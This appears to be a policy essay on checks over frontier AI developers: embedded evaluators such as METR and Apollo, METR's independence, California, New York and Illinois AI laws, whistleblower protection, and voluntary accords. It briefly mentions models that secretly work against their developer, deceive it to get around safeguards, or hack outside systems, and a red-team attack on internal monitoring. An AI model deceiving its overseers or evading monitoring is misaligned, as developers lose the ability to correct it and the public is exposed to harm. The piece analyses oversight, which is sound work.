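OpenAI followed in part on November 16, when it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

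In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of access like an employee's. OpenAI gives each group the material it considers necessary for an agreed project. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. That right is useful, but an employee's account may be the only evidence that a warning was ignored, and Apollo couldn't then publish the account without OpenAI's confirmation.

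### Is METR independent enough?

METR now helps check both companies. To review Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). It reviewed the August report in two parts, on October 20 and November 5. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned some of Anthropic's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

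The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. It has only about 35 staff. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a program at the RAND Corporation, to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time.

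METR accepts no payment for its assessments but does accept free use of the companies' models (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*), which Gyges points out is worth a lot of money. In August, METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments, which should make it less dependent on any single donor. It would still struggle to study the best models without the developers' cooperation.

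Some of the best evidence for Gyges's argument comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR admits there that its need for good relations with companies affected how hard it resisted some redactions, and that it left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. But a captured evaluator would be unlikely to disclose this, and METR has published findings that reflect badly on the companies it evaluates. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a researcher from Redwood, also found weaknesses.

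These ties should lower people's trust in METR's approval more than their trust in its criticism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 models have a serious hidden flaw and that evaluators raise no false alarms. A strict evaluator that reports 80 percent of the flaws would pass 84 models, of which 4, or about 5 percent, would be flawed. A friendly evaluator that reports only 30 percent would pass 94, of which 14, or about 15 percent, would be flawed. The public could still believe the friendly evaluator when it reports a flaw, because it raises no false alarms.

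Gyges is right that METR can't do what a bank supervisor does. METR is more like a well-informed witness, who can tell the public what it has seen but can't order a company to do anything. The comparison with banking was Amodei's, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says METR has not meant to claim that it audits anyone or provides "meaningful oversight".

### What state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law also bans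 false statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same revenue threshold, and the state has already opened registration for covered companies.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
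| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue for the fine | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

These fines are tiny for the companies involved. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes. An investigation would do more harm to a company's reputation than to its finances.

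The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In California, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to get around safeguards can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the company did not have to report it.

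Illinois goes further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 and which takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits will make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework unnoticed. But if auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own rules, a company with undemanding rules will pass easily.

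All three laws could lose much of their force if Congress displaces them, as several of the companies want.

### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee can report things that an outside evaluator would never think to ask about. On September 29, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

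SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, either to the authorities or to a manager with the power to investigate. The same protection covers reports that a developer has violated SB 53. Companies can't use contracts to prevent these reports, which limits the harm from agreements like OpenAI's old non-disparagement clauses. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

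SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on chips and sees something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct, but much reckless behavior in AI development is legal. Embedded evaluators are not employees of the companies they study, so SB 53 presumably doesn't protect them either. SB 53 also protects reports to the authorities but not posts on X like Jacob Coxon's.

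### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signers were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control it describes:

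1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

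It makes sense for an internal checking team to report directly to a board committee. Such a committee would have had a better chance of hearing about OpenAI's early warnings before the attack on Hugging Face.

But the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense. For now, the accord has the same weakness as the original Responsible Care program, because a company can sign, do very little and still benefit from looking as responsible as the other signers. Unlike that program, though, it requires an outside evaluator.

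The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web, the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Sharing alerts could be valuable, since Anthropic found its own break-ins only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. The testing promise is much weaker, because each company can decide where testing is appropriate.

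### What each check leaves to trust

An outside check may help the public judge whether a company is honest or competent, or it may make it easier for the company to act on its values despite pressure from competitors.

| Check | What it helps with | What the public must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Honesty, and competence where good tests exist | That the company will keep letting them in and act on their findings |
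| California and New York reporting rules | Honesty about frameworks and the worst incidents | That the company's framework is strict enough |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Honesty and competence in following the framework | That auditors will not compete to be lenient |
| Whistleblower protection | Honesty | That someone notices a danger and dares to report it |
| White House accord | Competence, if companies carry it out | That they carry it out |
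| Paris Call | Competence, through shared warnings | That companies share bad news promptly |

None of these checks gives a company much more freedom to act on its safety intentions. The state laws help slightly because they hold big rivals to the same paperwork, so a careful developer is no longer at a disadvantage for doing it. But a company that delays a model for safety can still lose customers to one that does not.

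In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen proposes two changes that would bring oversight of AI closer to that of nuclear power. Companies would fund evaluators through an independent nonprofit grantmaker and disclose the terms on which they hire them. Congress would authorize a self-regulatory organization, which could certify evaluators, set rules for developers and enforce them. Companies would then no longer pay their evaluators directly or be able to dismiss them without consequences.

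A lot would depend on who ran the organization. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, by one of the researchers who studied Responsible Care, says that effective programs tend to combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. If the companies controlled the new body and the government did not step in, they could set weak rules and truthfully say they had followed them.
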